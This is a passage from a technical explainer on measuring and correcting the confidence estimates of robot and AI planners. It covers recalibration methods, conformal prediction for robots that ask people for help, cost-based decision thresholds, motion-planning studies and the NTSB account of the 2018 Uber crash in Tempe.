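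The cause is less certain. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points, so post-training clearly affects how the two answers add up. They hypothesize that the scores moved in opposite directions because Llama's developers put more weight on helpfulness and Qwen's on truthfulness. The comparison can't test this, because the two companies' methods differ in many other ways. Two of the Llama models also gave readable answers only about 60% of the time before post-training.

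When a scenario stated the success rate, all the models repeated it and their answers added up to 100%. A developer could therefore probably make a planner's answers coherent by including the robot's measured success rate in the planner's instructions, but a planner that only repeats that rate can't pick out the attempts that are likely to fail.

Anyone with access to the planner can run the same check before the robot moves by asking in one session for the probability that the arm will put the bottle on the rack within 60 seconds, and in a fresh session for the probability that it won't. If the two answers regularly add up to 115% over a few dozen tasks, the planner's numbers are unfit for use as probabilities. If they add up to 100%, the numbers are worth testing against real outcomes.

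## Correct the number with recorded outcomes

When a robot's confidence is consistently wrong, an engineer can correct its probability estimates without retraining it or changing how it moves and makes choices. This correction, called recalibration, involves fitting a rule that converts each stated probability into the success rate recorded in trials where the robot stated that probability.

### Fit on some trials and test on others

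The engineer first collects trials with a stated probability and a known outcome, under the conditions in which the robot will work, and splits them into two sets. She fits the correction on the first set, then checks on the second whether the corrected numbers get a better Brier or log score than the raw ones. The check needs separate trials because a rule that memorised every outcome in the first set would score perfectly there without helping to predict the next grasp.

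The split should keep each day's or setup's data together on one side. If two frames from the same grasp end up on opposite sides, the test repeats evidence that was already used to fit the correction.

### Temperature, Platt and binned corrections

Temperature scaling, which Correia Marques and colleagues applied to their image networks, fits only one number, the temperature, and divides every score by it. In the warehouse network from the previous section, a temperature of 2 turns scores of 4, 2 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0, so "pallet" gets 67% instead of 87%. "Pallet" remains the top answer at any temperature, because the division doesn't change the order of the scores. The network was right about 80% of new images, so if all images had these scores, the best temperature would be about 1.27, which gives 80%.

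Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b. For a single probability of success c, it calculates the corrected probability c′ from

ln(c′/(1 − c′)) = a · ln(c/(1 − c)) + b.

Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is 0 and a is 1 divided by the temperature.

A binned correction replaces each stated probability with the observed success rate of its bin. Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data so that the corrected probability never falls as the stated one rises. Suppose grasps rated 0.55 had succeeded 29 times in 40 (72.5%) and grasps rated 0.75 had succeeded 42 times in 60 (70%). Isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give both 71%.

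The table shows these methods applied to the 200 grasps from the earlier example, using a temperature of 1.8 and a Platt curve with a = 0.39 and b = 0.37.

| Stated | Observed | Temperature | Platt | Binned or isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

With two outcomes, a temperature above 1 pulls every estimate towards 0.5, so it lowers 0.55 to 0.53, although the grasps rated 0.55 succeeded 60% of the time. Platt scaling can lower the high estimates and raise the low ones.

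All three methods keep the grasps in the same order, so the arm's AUROC stays at 0.62.

### How much data each correction needs

Every fitted number contains chance error from the recorded trials. A correction with K bins, fitted to N trials, adds on average about K × p(1 − p)/N to the Brier score on new trials, where p is a typical success rate. For the arm, p(1 − p) is about 0.19. With 200 grasps, three bins add 0.003 and twenty bins add 0.019. The miscalibration added only 0.0097, so a correction with twenty bins would make the score worse. Platt scaling fits two numbers and adds about 0.002.

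With 2,000 grasps, twenty bins would also add only 0.002. Temperature or Platt scaling is therefore the better choice with a few dozen to a few hundred trials (VLAConf fitted its Platt curves to 50 trials per suite). Binned and isotonic corrections are worth considering from about a thousand trials, especially if the errors follow a pattern that Platt scaling's two parameters can't describe.

### A correction that passed in simulation

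Argüello Ron and colleagues fitted all three kinds of correction on rendered images of their disaster arena and applied them unchanged to photographs of the real one. The table shows the ECE on the photographs.

| Correction | Terrain classifier | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403 | 0.035 |
| Temperature | 0.067 | 0.642 |
| Platt | 0.073 | 0.245 |
| Isotonic | 0.071 | 0.248 |

The terrain classifier was overconfident by about 40 points on both kinds of image, so a correction fitted to one also suited the other. The Platt and isotonic versions corrected each class separately, which can change the top answer. Here they raised accuracy on the photographs from 58% to 65% and 67%, respectively.

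YOLO needed a different correction in each setting. It was badly overconfident on the rendered images, so its scores were divided by a fitted temperature of 19. This cut the ECE on other rendered images from 0.448 to 0.201, so the correction would have passed a test in simulation. On the photographs, the same correction made YOLO underconfident. It was right on about 98.5% of the few pixels it labelled, but its average confidence on them fell to roughly 35%.

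### Ensembles and their cost

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. If five networks give a grasp 99%, 95%, 90%, 60% and 46%, the ensemble reports 78%, and the spread suggests that the 99% was partly due to luck in training. The average still needs testing and may need its own Platt curve.

Five networks need about five times the computation and memory, which is a lot for a robot that runs on a battery and must react in a fraction of a second. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tried using a single language model instead, asking it the same question 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counting the answers. This took 20 times as long as asking once. In some cases none of the 20 answers was right, so the correct option got a probability of zero.

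An ensemble's spread can also be too narrow in one task and too wide in another. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) studied software that turns pushes on a joystick into movements of a seven-joint arm. The software gives a range that should contain the movement the person intends 90% of the time. In a simple navigation task, the ranges from a five-network ensemble were right 82% of the time. In a cup-grasping task they were always right, but about 17 times as wide as the ranges from a conformal method that was right 94% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ensemble's ranges extended one standard deviation to each side, which covers only 68% of a bell curve. A multiplier fitted to recorded trials would probably have helped.

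### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a corrected probability. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer. Suppose the user chooses 90%, and a kitchen robot has a record of 19 requests with known right answers.

1. For each recorded request, the software calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
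2. It sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
3. It multiplies 19 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 18, and takes the 18th smallest score as the threshold. (If the result isn't a whole number, it rounds up.)
4. For a new request, it returns every answer whose error score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 18th smallest score is 0.70, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. When asked for "the bowl", the model might give 55% to the plastic bowl, 35% to the metal one and 10% to the ceramic one, so the set would contain the plastic and metal bowls. If the plastic bowl had 93%, it would be the only answer in the set.

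If the new request comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated, though a poor model will produce larger sets.

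A 90% target needs at least 9 recorded cases, and a 99% target needs at least 99. With only eight cases and a 90% target, the software would need the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so it would have to return every answer.

### What the guarantee covers

For an allowed error rate ε, the guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability covers the random draw of the recorded cases and of the new one. It is an average over cases like the recorded ones. It doesn't apply to each case, or to each kind of case. If 80% of requests are clear and the set always contains the right answer for them, the target of 90% is met even if the set is right for only half of the ambiguous ones.

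A record may also be unrepresentative by chance. With 19 cases and a 90% target, there is about an 8% chance that the resulting threshold will be right less than 80% of the time in the long run. To reduce this risk, Ren and colleagues use 400 recorded cases and a stricter threshold. To be 99% sure of being right at least 85% of the time, they have to calibrate as if the target were about 89%.

### Robots that ask for help

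Roboticists already used conformal prediction for tasks such as fault detection. Ren and colleagues, at Princeton and Google DeepMind, were to their knowledge the first to apply it to robots that plan with a language model. In their method, KnowNo, the size of the prediction set determines when the robot asks a person.

The model receives a text description of the scene and an instruction, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and prompts the model to choose a letter. The probabilities of the five letters serve as scores. Scoring letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length. If the conformal set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. Labelling 400 scenarios took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for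 longer ones.

The table shows two tests on real robots. In the first, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. In the second, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen. "Simple Set" adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches a threshold. The researchers tuned that threshold in simulation so that both methods planned correctly at the same rate.

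| Test | Method | Right plan | Task done | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food | Never ask | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never ask | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still needed help at least once in 92% of trials in the food test.

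In the kitchen, the robot finished 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers the choice of step, and it applies only when the scene description is right, the arm can do what the plan requires and the person answers correctly.

It also doesn't apply to the tasks the robot does without asking. In the kitchen test, the robot acted alone in 33% of tasks, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans were for tasks it did alone, it planned only 61% of those tasks correctly.

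KnowNo asks for help more often when it uses a weaker language model. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, it still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks.

### When the arm can't do the task

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the arm can carry out any plan. The robot generates ten possible movements, and a world model predicts the result of each. One vision-language model describes the predicted results, and a second estimates the probability that each description matches what the user wants, with "none of the above" as an additional option.

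If the conformal set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks a question, such as which bin the cup should go in. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls, and the robot later learns from the correction.

The second model lists what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is, then rates the options under each meaning. This matters when the instruction is "my dominant-hand side" and all ten movements put a block in the right-hand hole. Without the list of meanings, the model tends to pick the right-hand hole and ignore that the user may be left-handed.

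The researchers recorded 80 scenarios, half of them with ambiguous instructions, and set a target of 85%. For each task, they then ran 20 trials with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones, so each trial accounts for 5 percentage points in the table.

| Task and instruction | Arm alone | Best-rated movement, no questions | Calibrated, with questions | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
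| Nut on peg (simulated), clear | 45% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Nut on peg (simulated), ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |
| Cup in bin, clear | 35% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Cup in bin, ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Block in hole, clear | 30% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Block in hole, ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |

Asking helped with ambiguous instructions and made almost no difference with clear ones. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the conformal threshold, because the uncalibrated version couldn't ask questions.

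People had to control the robot during about 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched and chose when to step in, and 16% when disagreement in an ensemble triggered a request for help. In the block task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Each question counts as one step, so these figures give little weight to the effort of answering it.

Yuan and colleagues' guarantee is about choosing the right option, and it counts a justified request for help as correct. It doesn't cover completing the task, which is what the final averages measure. The researchers say the 85% average in the cup task corroborates the guarantee, but the averages for the nut and the block were only 67.5% and 72.5%. They attribute the lower averages to the world model, whose predictions the guarantee assumes to be right.

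According to their appendix, Yuan and colleagues drew the instructions for the cup test from the same list they had used for calibration, though they generated new movements. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the calibration works on new wordings. The simulated test did use new instructions.

The mix of recorded cases also affects the threshold. When two options are equally valid, they can't both have a probability above 50%, so nearly all the ambiguous scenarios had error scores between 0.5 and 0.7. With 80 cases and an 85% target, the threshold is the 69th smallest score, which falls in that range. A household that gives mostly clear instructions would need a new set of recorded cases.

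### When the set contains every class

Argüello Ron and colleagues also applied conformal prediction to their terrain classifier, with coverage targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. The standard method returned all five classes for every patch of every image, so its sets always included the correct class but gave no information about which one it was.

The error score caused this. It was the sum of the class probabilities, from the most likely class down to the right one. The classifier gave almost 100% to one class nearly every time, so the sum was close to 1 whether that class was right or wrong. In 87% of the recorded cases, the score was within one ten-millionth of 1. This made the threshold 1, so every class passed. A weighted version, which gives more influence to recorded cases that resemble the new images, had the same problem.

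Softening the probabilities with a temperature of 12 shrank the sets to four classes on average at a target of 90%. These sets contained the correct class for 86% of the rendered patches and 93% of the photographed ones. At a target of 95%, the sets still contained every class. Anyone buying a system with a conformal guarantee should therefore ask how large its sets are on average, as well as how often they contain the correct class.

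### Moments in one trial are not separate cases

The ranking argument depends on the recorded cases and the new one being interchangeable. Successive moments in a trial aren't, because they largely repeat each other, as the photos of one chair did. Patches of one photograph also repeat each other. When Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled whole images instead of patches, the uncertainty in their calibration results roughly tripled, which means the patches gave only as much information as about one-ninth as many independent cases.

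Ren and colleagues solve this for longer tasks by treating the whole trial as one case and scoring it by its worst step. If the right options had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 in a three-step task, the error score is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. The resulting threshold covers all the steps together. Yuan and colleagues use the same idea.

The correction also works when a robot's actions affect the situations it meets next. In the recorded trials, each step follows only correct steps, so a robot that has made no mistakes meets the same kinds of situations as in the record. Once it makes a mistake, the trial counts as a failure, whatever happens next.

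This correction doesn't help if the robot's behaviour changes between trials. Suppose the arm from the earlier example starts skipping parts with a corrected probability below 65%. The skipped parts stay on the tray, so after an hour the arm faces mostly difficult ones, but its correction came from trays with the usual mix. For a similar reason, Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after their robot has learned from corrections.

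Changes in the surroundings have the same effect. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector that warns when a VLA is about to fail. The detector gives a warning when the estimated risk passes a conformal threshold, which becomes unreliable when clutter, lighting or the wording of instructions differs from the recorded trials. The researchers added trials with deliberate changes to these conditions to both training and calibration.

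This raised the detector's F1 score in all four of their comparisons. F1 combines the share of warnings that were justified with the share of failures that the detector caught. For one VLA on a real arm, it rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in arbitrary ways.

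### Thresholds that adapt during use

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold as outcomes come in. Zhao and colleagues use the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate the software currently uses to set its ranges, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next ranges. Each hit raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when there are nine hits for every miss.

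In the cup-grasping task, the original ranges contained the intended movement 53% of the time, while the adaptive ranges contained it 93% of the time. For a user who took very indirect paths, the rate rose from 69% to 90%.

The rule comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about where the cases come from. After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT),

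where α₁ is the starting value. With these settings and α₁ = 0.1, the limit is 181/T. For the first 181 steps, it therefore promises nothing. Bringing it down to 5 percentage points takes 3,620 steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually run for a limited time. In one of their tests, users moved the joystick in ways absent from the training data, and the trajectory was only about 35 steps long. The adaptive ranges did much better than the original ones, which were right less than 10% of the time, but didn't reach 90%.

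Even over a long run, the guarantee applies only to the average. A robot could meet it by giving very wide ranges during the approach and still miss repeatedly when it grasps.

The rule also needs the right answer after every step. Argüello Ron and colleagues had labels for their photographs, and their adaptive method produced sets that included the correct class 90.7% of the time, against a target of 90%, with an average of 3.5 classes per set. A rescue robot in a collapsed building has nobody to label the terrain as it goes, but an arm that picks parts can use a sensor in its gripper to check whether it held each one.

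Where outcomes are that easy to collect, the engineer can also keep checking an ordinary correction. If the arm's corrected estimate of 82% is still accurate, there is only about a 2% chance of fewer than 74 successes in 100 independent grasps. A result that low is a good reason to collect a new record and fit the correction again. A new gripper, a new type of part or a software update is also a good reason to do so, without waiting for failures.

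## Decide with an imperfect probability

A corrected probability is still an estimate, and many users have too few recorded outcomes to fit a correction. They must still decide whether to let the robot act. The accuracy they need depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### Set the threshold from the costs

Suppose a failed grasp costs 20, in whatever unit suits the workshop, and asking a person for help costs 1. If a grasp succeeds with probability p, acting costs 20 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 only if p is above 95%. In general, the robot should act if

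p > 1 − (cost of asking / cost of failure).

An arm that reports a 96% chance of success passes this test, because acting appears to cost only 0.8. If it succeeds in only 82% of such cases, like the arm in the earlier example, acting costs 3.6 on average. Over 100 grasps, the owner pays 360 instead of 100.

Understating the probability of success can also lead to worse decisions. An arm that states 90% but succeeds 99% of the time will ask for help every time, at a cost of 1, when acting would cost 0.2 on average. A moving robot may instead go slower than it needs to. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) tested a version of its method without the camera images. That version couldn't distinguish familiar regions from unfamiliar ones, so the robot moved equally slowly through both and took longer to reach its goals.

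The rule assumes the person always prevents the failure. If the person misses one in ten of the failures that would otherwise happen, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.1 × 20 × (1 − p), and the threshold drops slightly, to 94.4%. If the person misses half of them, it drops to 90%.

A wrong probability does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the right one. If a failed grasp costs 4 instead of 20, the threshold is 75%. Both 95% and 82% are above it, so the arm should act either way. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold, and the average error over the whole range can be a poor guide to the error there. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) argues that poor calibration makes confidence thresholds unreliable. It describes its own software as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.073 and a largest gap of 0.142 in any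 bin. That may be good enough for a threshold of 75%. But if a failed grasp costs 20 and a stated 96% is 7.3 points too high, acting has an expected cost of about 2.3, more than twice the cost of asking.

The same reasoning shows when a second look is worthwhile. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, uses simulation to estimate whether resolving an uncertainty would improve the best decision. For grasps that succeed 82% of the time, the arm should ask, at a cost of 1. Suppose a second camera could divide these grasps into two equal groups with success rates of 99% and 65%. The arm would act on the first group and ask about the second, for an average cost of 0.6, so the second look is worth up to 0.4 per grasp. If the success rates were 90% and 74%, the arm would ask about both groups and the second look would be worth nothing.

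### Combine the stated number with a short record

Twenty trials are too few to rely on alone and too many to ignore. A user can combine them with the stated number by treating that number as if it came from earlier trials. With a weight of ten trials, a stated 95% counts as 9.5 successes in ten. If the robot then succeeds in 15 of 20 real trials at that stated probability, the estimate is

(9.5 + 15) / (10 + 20) = 24.5/30, or about 82%.

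If you count a robot's stated probability c as equivalent to w trials, then after s successes in n actual trials the estimate is (wc + s)/(w + n). Statisticians call this updating a beta prior.

The weight of ten is a judgement, and the answer moves with it.

| Weight given to the stated 95% | Estimate after 15 successes in 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 92% |

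It is often easier to work out what weight on the robot's number would change the decision. If the loss from a failure is 20, the threshold for acting is 95%. No weight raises the estimate that high, so the robot should ask for help however much the user trusts its number. If the loss is 10, the threshold is 90%, and the robot should act only if the weight is above 60. Few users could justify counting the robot's number as more than 60 real trials.

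Past performance can also suggest a weight. Giving a stated 95% a weight of w amounts to assuming that the true rate typically differs from it by

√(0.95 × 0.05 / (w + 1)),

which is about 7 percentage points for a weight of 10 and 2 points for a weight of 100. If the same supplier's numbers were off by 13 points on similar jobs, a weight of about 2 is reasonable. If those numbers were always too high, reducing the weight isn't enough, and the user should lower the starting value as well. The 20 trials must also be new. If the supplier already used them to calibrate the robot, the formula counts them twice.

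The choice of weight matters less as the record grows. With 82 successes in 100 trials, weights from 2 to 50 give estimates from 82% to 86%. It also takes many successes to make up for a poor start. After 15 successes in 20 trials, with a weight of ten, the robot would need 80 more successes in a row to bring the estimate to 95%.

### Tasks with many steps

If a task has ten independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. At 82% per step, it succeeds only 14% of the time. An error of 13 points per step becomes an error of 46 points for the task. To finish the whole task 95% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step 99.5% of the time.

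Some planners choose actions by multiplying the success probabilities of the steps. In *STAP* (2022), a network estimates each skill's probability of success from the current state and the proposed movement. Another model predicts the state that each skill will leave behind, and the planner searches for the movements with the highest product. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses the same formula. Each probability takes into account the predicted state after the previous step, so the steps don't have to be independent in the ordinary sense. Multiplying the average success rates of ten skills measured separately ignores how each step affects the next.

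Picking the highest product also favours plans whose chances of success have been overestimated. Suppose a planner compares 20 plans that each have a true success rate of 60%, and its estimates have independent, bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The plan it picks will have an estimate of about 79% on average. The estimates therefore need to be checked on the plans the robot chose.

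Shared causes of failure also affect the chance that every lift succeeds. Suppose half of all trays hold dry parts, which the arm lifts 97% of the time, and half hold oily parts, which it lifts 67% of the time. The average is still 82%, but the chance of ten successes in a row on a tray is 38% instead of 14%, because failures cluster on the oily trays and more trays have none. If a single cause decided all ten lifts, the chance would be 82%.

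Shared causes have the opposite effect on retries. If two attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 96.8% of the time, enough to pass a threshold of 95%. With the two kinds of tray, that chance drops to 94.5%, below the threshold, because a failed first attempt is evidence that the tray is oily, and the second attempt then has only about a 70% chance of succeeding.

One step can also make the next more difficult. For example, a part that the arm puts down slightly crooked is harder to pick up again. *ManiSkillFormer* (2026) warns that such errors may accumulate, and counts a long task as a success only if the robot completes the entire sequence. In an 11-step task with toy bricks, a cup and a bowl, it tracks the share of attempts that have succeeded so far after each step. The difference between the systems it compares becomes evident at steps 7 to 9, where the robot pours out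 the cup. A user who keeps the same kind of record can measure the success rate of the whole task without assuming that the steps are independent, and can see at which steps the attempts fail.

### How much miscalibration changes a car's path

Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Toyota Research Institute have tested how poor predictions affect a planner. The planner steers a car around other vehicles and uses the covariance of each vehicle's predicted position. They gave it predictions from two closely related networks, Trajectron++ and HAICU. HAICU can also use uncertainty about what each object is, such as a 70% chance that it is a bicycle.

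The original study, *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Ivanovic, Itkina and colleagues, 2024), used recorded traffic. HAICU predicted other vehicles better than Trajectron++, with a log score of −2.96 against −2.30 (lower is better, and scores for continuous positions can be negative). The resulting plans were almost the same, differing from the real car's path by an average of 0.449 m with HAICU and 0.454 m with Trajectron++.

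The test gave bad predictions little chance to do damage. The software put the car back on its recorded path after every step, so errors couldn't build up. Both versions had the same goal and were penalized for leaving the same reference path. The nearest vehicle was typically more than 8 m away, and the badly predicted vehicles in the examples mostly posed no danger. Both networks also predicted the next moment accurately, and the planner could correct later for errors about the more distant future. Ivanovic and colleagues suggest that planners can be made robust to miscalibration, but that claim holds at most for conditions this forgiving.

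Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) removed the resets in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*. In the nuPlan driving simulator, the consequences of the car's earlier decisions carried forward, and other vehicles reacted to it. They also tried a crude predictor that assumes every vehicle keeps its present speed and direction, with a fixed standard deviation of 14 cm. The table shows the results for predictions 8 seconds ahead. The driving score is nuPlan's overall score, and higher is better.

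| Predictor | Log score | ECE | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 3.29 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 1.95 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Constant speed | 1,720 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

This time the choice of predictor mattered. With predictions only 3 seconds ahead, the driving scores were much closer, at 0.64, 0.72 and 0.70, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05.

Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's advantage to better calibration, but the evidence for that is mixed. HAICU and Trajectron++ had the same ECE. HAICU had a better log score, but that score rewards accurate and narrow predictions as well as good calibration. The constant-speed predictor was very overconfident and still drove better than Trajectron++, probably because many vehicles in nuPlan keep a nearly constant speed. nuPlan also has no data on class uncertainty, so the driving test lacked the input that distinguishes HAICU.

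A further experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of calibration. The researchers multiplied every predicted covariance by a fixed factor and kept the predicted positions unchanged. The table shows the driving scores, which have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.06.

| Covariance multiplied by | HAICU | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
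| 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Moderate changes made little difference. HAICU's best score, 0.77, is within chance variation of its unscaled score of 0.73. Greatly overstating uncertainty probably did hurt, since the scores in both columns fall towards the bottom. The driving score for Trajectron++ falls almost steadily, although Shah and colleagues describe its results as erratic, with no clear trend in any measure.

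Overstating the covariance hurts because the planner keeps the car out of an ellipse around each vehicle, which contains the vehicle's future position with a chosen probability. Raising either the covariance or the chosen probability widens the ellipse. If that probability were 95%, dividing the covariance by three would have the same effect as lowering the probability to 63%. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a miscalibrated predictor from an overcautious planner. A user can also offset an error that is the same everywhere with one adjustment to the chosen probability.

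A single correction for all predictions is not enough when the error varies from one situation to another. *CCTR* (Cao, Chen and Wang, 2024) fits a separate temperature for each prediction, based on its context and history. It reports improvements of 11% to 22% in calibration and 17% to 46% in motion planning. Correcting each case separately may explain the larger effect, though the planners differ too much for a direct comparison.

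### Tempe: a failure between estimate and action

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, reconstructs what the software recorded.

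| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Along the next lane or not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

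The crash shows how a system can detect an object in time and still fail to act on it. It doesn't show that the system's probabilities were miscalibrated, because the published record gives labels and predicted paths but no probabilities to compare with outcomes.

Each time the software relabeled the object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The decision to brake depended on where the object was going, and several seconds of positions could have shown that, whatever the object was. Even a perfectly calibrated 70% probability that the object was a bicycle would not have helped as long as the software discarded those positions. The software also didn't assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

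Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause. At about 43 mph, the car covered roughly 19 m in that second. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because its design allowed hard braking only if that could prevent a collision entirely. This rule set a fixed threshold for weighing the harms of braking against its benefits, and it gave no value to hitting someone at a lower speed.

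The rule also relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over when needed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber assumed that help from its operators would be easy to get and reliable, but it rarely checked the in-car videos that could have shown otherwise.

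Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during self-driving. Assuming ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

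### When to disregard the number

Without a record of outcomes, the owner can't tell from a stated 95% whether the true success rate is above or below a threshold of 95%. The owner can instead treat every success rate as equally likely at first and run supervised trials. Eighteen successes in a row then bring the estimate to 95%. Supporting a claim of "at least 95%" with 95% confidence would take 59 in a row, but choosing the option with the better average outcome requires only the best estimate. If a failure is 10,000 times as bad as asking, the threshold is 99.99%, and the estimate reaches it after 9,998 successes in a row. In that case, the robot should keep asking, or the owner should find a way to make failure less harmful.

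A success rate recorded under other conditions deserves little more trust than no record. After a change of gripper, parts or lighting, the user can make the old rate the starting value in the formula and give it a weight of perhaps five trials, so that new results soon outweigh it. If the change could make failure dangerous, a person should supervise the new trials.

The user should also disregard a number if nobody can name the event it refers to. The cost of 20 is for a dropped part, so a threshold based on it can't apply to an average of movement probabilities. A collision probability refers to a clear event, but if the tracking data are too poor for it ever to reach the alarm level, a low value is no reason to proceed. A number without a defined event may still be useful for ranking. If low-rated attempts have failed more often, a person with time to check ten attempts out of a hundred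 should check the ten with the lowest ratings.

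## Show confidence to the people who rely on it

A person has to see a robot's confidence ratings to check the ten lowest-rated attempts out of a hundred. Displaying the ratings helps if people then accept the robot's correct decisions and overrule its wrong ones. But a display can also make people more willing to accept all of its decisions, right or wrong, or change how they feel about the robot without changing what they do.

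### Trust, reliance and joint accuracy

Experiments on confidence displays measure three outcomes. Reported trust is how much people say they trust the machine when they fill in a questionnaire. Reliance is how much they depend on it in practice, for example by leaving it in control or following its advice. Joint accuracy is the share of decisions that are right after the person has accepted or overruled the machine.

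A display can raise joint accuracy without helping people spot the machine's errors. Suppose a machine sorts parts correctly 82% of the time, and an inspector working alone would be right 60% of the time. If she accepts 80% of its decisions at random and makes the rest herself, about 78% of the parts end up in the right place. If a display leads her to accept 95%, the figure rises to 81%, although she has become no better at spotting errors. On a batch where the machine is right only 40% of the time, the same change lowers joint accuracy from 44% to 41%, because she is relying more on a machine that is less accurate than she is.

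### Displays on robots

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied people operating a robot whose reliability dropped at certain times. Some of the feedback showed the operators how confident the robot was. The researchers measured trust during the run because a questionnaire given afterwards tends to reflect mostly the beginning and end.

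Their co-author Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that the feedback made no difference to trust. Operators divided control between themselves and the robot better, but they had a higher workload and switched between control modes more often. A trust questionnaire alone would have suggested that the display was useless, although the display improved reliance. Yanco's summary doesn't give the sizes of these effects, so we can't tell from it whether the better division of control was worth the extra work. A project report on the grants site Grantome also describes a higher workload but states that status feedback can improve trust. The project covered several studies, so the two statements about trust may refer to different ones.

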